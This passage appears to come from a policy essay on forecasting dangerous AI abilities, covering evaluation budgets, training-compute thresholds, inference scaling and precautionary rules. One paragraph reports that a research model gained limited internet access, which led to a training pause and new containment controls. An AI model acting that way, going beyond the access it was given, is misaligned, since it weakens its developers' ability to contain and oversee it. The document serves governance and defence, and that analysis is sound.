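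Even a sudden gain can come with some warning. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were closed models, so defenders could start preparing before anyone could download an equivalent. AISI cautions that the lag it has measured between closed and open models does not predict how soon open models will match those jumps. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so a good score on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

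### Testing with large budgets

If money is the main barrier, evaluators can find out what will soon be cheap by paying today's price for it. A test with k times the usual budget shows roughly what the usual budget will buy in

ln(k) / g

years. If prices fall tenfold a year, five times the budget looks about eight months ahead, and a thousand times the budget looks three years ahead.

The Lyptus study shows how much a test with a small token budget can underestimate a model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a cybersecurity time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Horizons on these tasks had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped at two million tokens would have placed the model about ten months behind its real ability.

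Such tests can be quite cheap. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network, which costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But looking three years ahead would take a thousand times that budget, or about $85,000 an attempt, so evaluators would have to reserve such tests for a few especially dangerous abilities.

A model that lacks some essential idea may fail even at $85,000, and its successor may succeed at $85. An evaluator who treats the expensive failure as proof that the next three years are safe is assuming the cost-reduction reading is true.

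### Rules based on training compute

Many rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. California's law combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold. A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26 operations alone.

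A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first requires 10^26 operations would require fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months. At a threefold annual fall, the same reduction would take about two years.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several well-known models, and these estimates show the erosion clearly.

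| Model | Release | Training operations | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, is below the EU's training-compute threshold but scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, which is above it. Kimi K2.5 also comes within two points of GPT-5, which took about 11 times as much computing to train, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative.

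The same limit also covers more models as companies spend more. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the limit would exempt more capable models, while lowering it would cover more developers whose models pose little risk.

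### Inference and the limits

Inference compute, the computing used to run a model, creates a further problem. The EU, US and UK threshold rules attach no duty to it (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). In February 2025, Ord warned that its rapid growth would "derail" governance by training thresholds (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*), but by October he said only that it "complicates" such rules (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*).

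In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. Nobody could afford that for every task, but the worry is that somebody will do it for a few important ones.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this concern against benchmark data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The work was part of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute whose proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. On GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that larger models reached with 111,300. The article reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

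Both figures roughly agree with Ord's example. Making up for a thousandfold difference in training would take about 3,000 times more inference at the lower rate and 16,000 times more at the higher one. The disagreement is about whether more inference can still make up for less training at that scale.

Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens eventually stopped helping in every period, and that models with more training did better at any inference budget. In a comparison of two OpenAI models released together, the larger one also gained more from each extra token on the harder tests. A small model therefore has the most trouble catching up on the tasks regulators worry about most. But the point at which extra tokens stop helping has generally risen over time. Ord also expects plateaus, and neither author thinks governments should abandon training thresholds.

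### Thresholds as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they should only select which models deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous those models are. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this use in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute suits it because compute is easy to calculate, computing providers can verify it, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Tests of the finished model should then determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also assigns separate functions to compute, capability and risk thresholds, with compute as the first filter.

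Using compute as a filter answers the complaint that it is a crude measure, since a crude filter can still save regulators a lot of work. It is a weaker answer to the case of Kimi K2.5, because a filter fails if it misses some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

Heim and Koessler expect regulators to adjust the limit. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Regulators would have reason to raise it if experience shows that models just above the limit are fairly harmless, or if the rules start to burden many small developers.

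Ord suggests a second, lower limit for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would catch more of the right models but make the rule harder to apply. Regulators could also select models by testing their abilities with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Office could already do this, because EU law lets it designate models based on their capabilities, but California would have to change its law.

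An international agreement would leave less room for such adjustments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of checking that countries comply.

Compute limits have an advantage under the breakthrough reading because a very large training run is visible before anyone knows what the model can do. This helps only if the breakthrough comes from a large run and not from a clever method used in a small one.

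### Acting before an ability appears

If abilities can arrive without an expensive precursor, a company that waits for evidence of an ability will already have the dangerous model when that evidence appears. Companies would therefore need safeguards in place before training, limits on how their own staff use a new model, and rules triggered by expected abilities as well as observed ones.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it had not relied on observations of its current models, so a rule that required observation would not yet have applied.

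The drawback is that outsiders can't check a company's expectations. A company under commercial pressure could decide that it expects nothing unusual, and nobody could prove it wrong until later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe.

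Reviewing internal use closes a gap that Ord identifies in the EU's rules, whose threshold triggers oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market. Until then, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Ord cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. It repeatedly used extra computing to play better Go, then learned to play that well without it. Within 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Ord doubts that developers have made this method work for language models, but still recommends requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

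Reviews between stages can't prevent trouble during training. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The model gained this access at the research stage, before a review for staff use would have applied. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Both measures are well suited to the breakthrough reading because neither depends on predicting which new ability will appear.

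### The cost of choosing the wrong reading

A smooth price curve may falsely reassure a government that wrongly relies on the falling-costs reading, because the curve covers only what AI can already do. If a dangerous ability arrived as suddenly as high scores on ARC-AGI-3 did, an official who had planned for three years of warning would have only the few months that open models take to catch up.

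Wrongly expecting breakthroughs also does harm. Restrictions adopted to prepare for them keep useful products from people and burden small developers most. The restrictions may also lapse after a few false alarms, leaving none in place when a breakthrough does come.

A few false alarms could lead a government to abandon a policy worth keeping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $1 billion each time and prevents $10 billion of damage if a dangerous ability suddenly appears. It is worth taking whenever the chance of such an ability appearing is above 10%. If the chance is 15%, the policy is a good one, but there is a 61% chance that the precaution will prove unnecessary the first three times, and a government that gives up after three false alarms would then drop it.

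Those three false alarms would hardly be evidence against the policy. If the true chance were only 5%, which would make the precaution a waste of money, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 86%. Three alarms are too few to distinguish that case from one in which the precaution is worth its cost.

One remedy is to make precautions temporary from the start. Heim and Koessler would let regulators impose some safeguards based on compute alone and remove them later if they prove unnecessary. If everyone knows in advance which test results will end a restriction, lifting it looks less like an admission of error.

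Governments should also be more cautious about steps that nobody can reverse. They can lift a restriction that turns out to be excessive, but a developer can't recall published weights, and AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from their copies. A six-month delay before publishing a model with dangerous abilities therefore seems easier to justify than a broad ban on research. The case for a delay is weaker for models without them, because open models help researchers and let people keep their data private.

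### Measures useful under both readings

Some of the most useful measures are cheap and don't require anyone to decide between the readings first.

Developers could publish the cost of every benchmark score, as *The Price of Progress* recommends, and preferably report scores at several budgets. If a model's success rate on a dangerous task is still rising at the largest budget, someone who spends more may already be able to get the ability, and defenders can estimate when it will be cheap. If the rate levels off near zero, spending more on that model is not enough to get the ability, and the next model needs careful testing before anyone uses it.

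Publishing failures would make those estimates more accurate. On the Erdős benchmark, counting only the successes made a solution look 44 times cheaper than it was. If prices fall tenfold a year, an error of that size makes the estimated date when an ability becomes affordable about 20 months too early. For dangerous abilities, developers should probably give details of the failures to a government institute instead of publishing them, since a list of near misses could help an attacker.

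Forecast questions that specify a budget would also help defenders. If forecasters think an open-weight model is much more likely to complete a dangerous task by the end of 2027 for $1 million than for $1,000, defenders can plan for a warning period while the task is still expensive. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, forecasters expect little or no such period, and safeguards have to be ready earlier.

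Companies could tie their own triggers to these forecasts, for example by agreeing to strengthen security once the median probability passes 20%. That would leave them less room to choose whichever expectation suits them. The tests that show whether the forecasts were right would still be expensive, but a public body such as AISI could pay for them.
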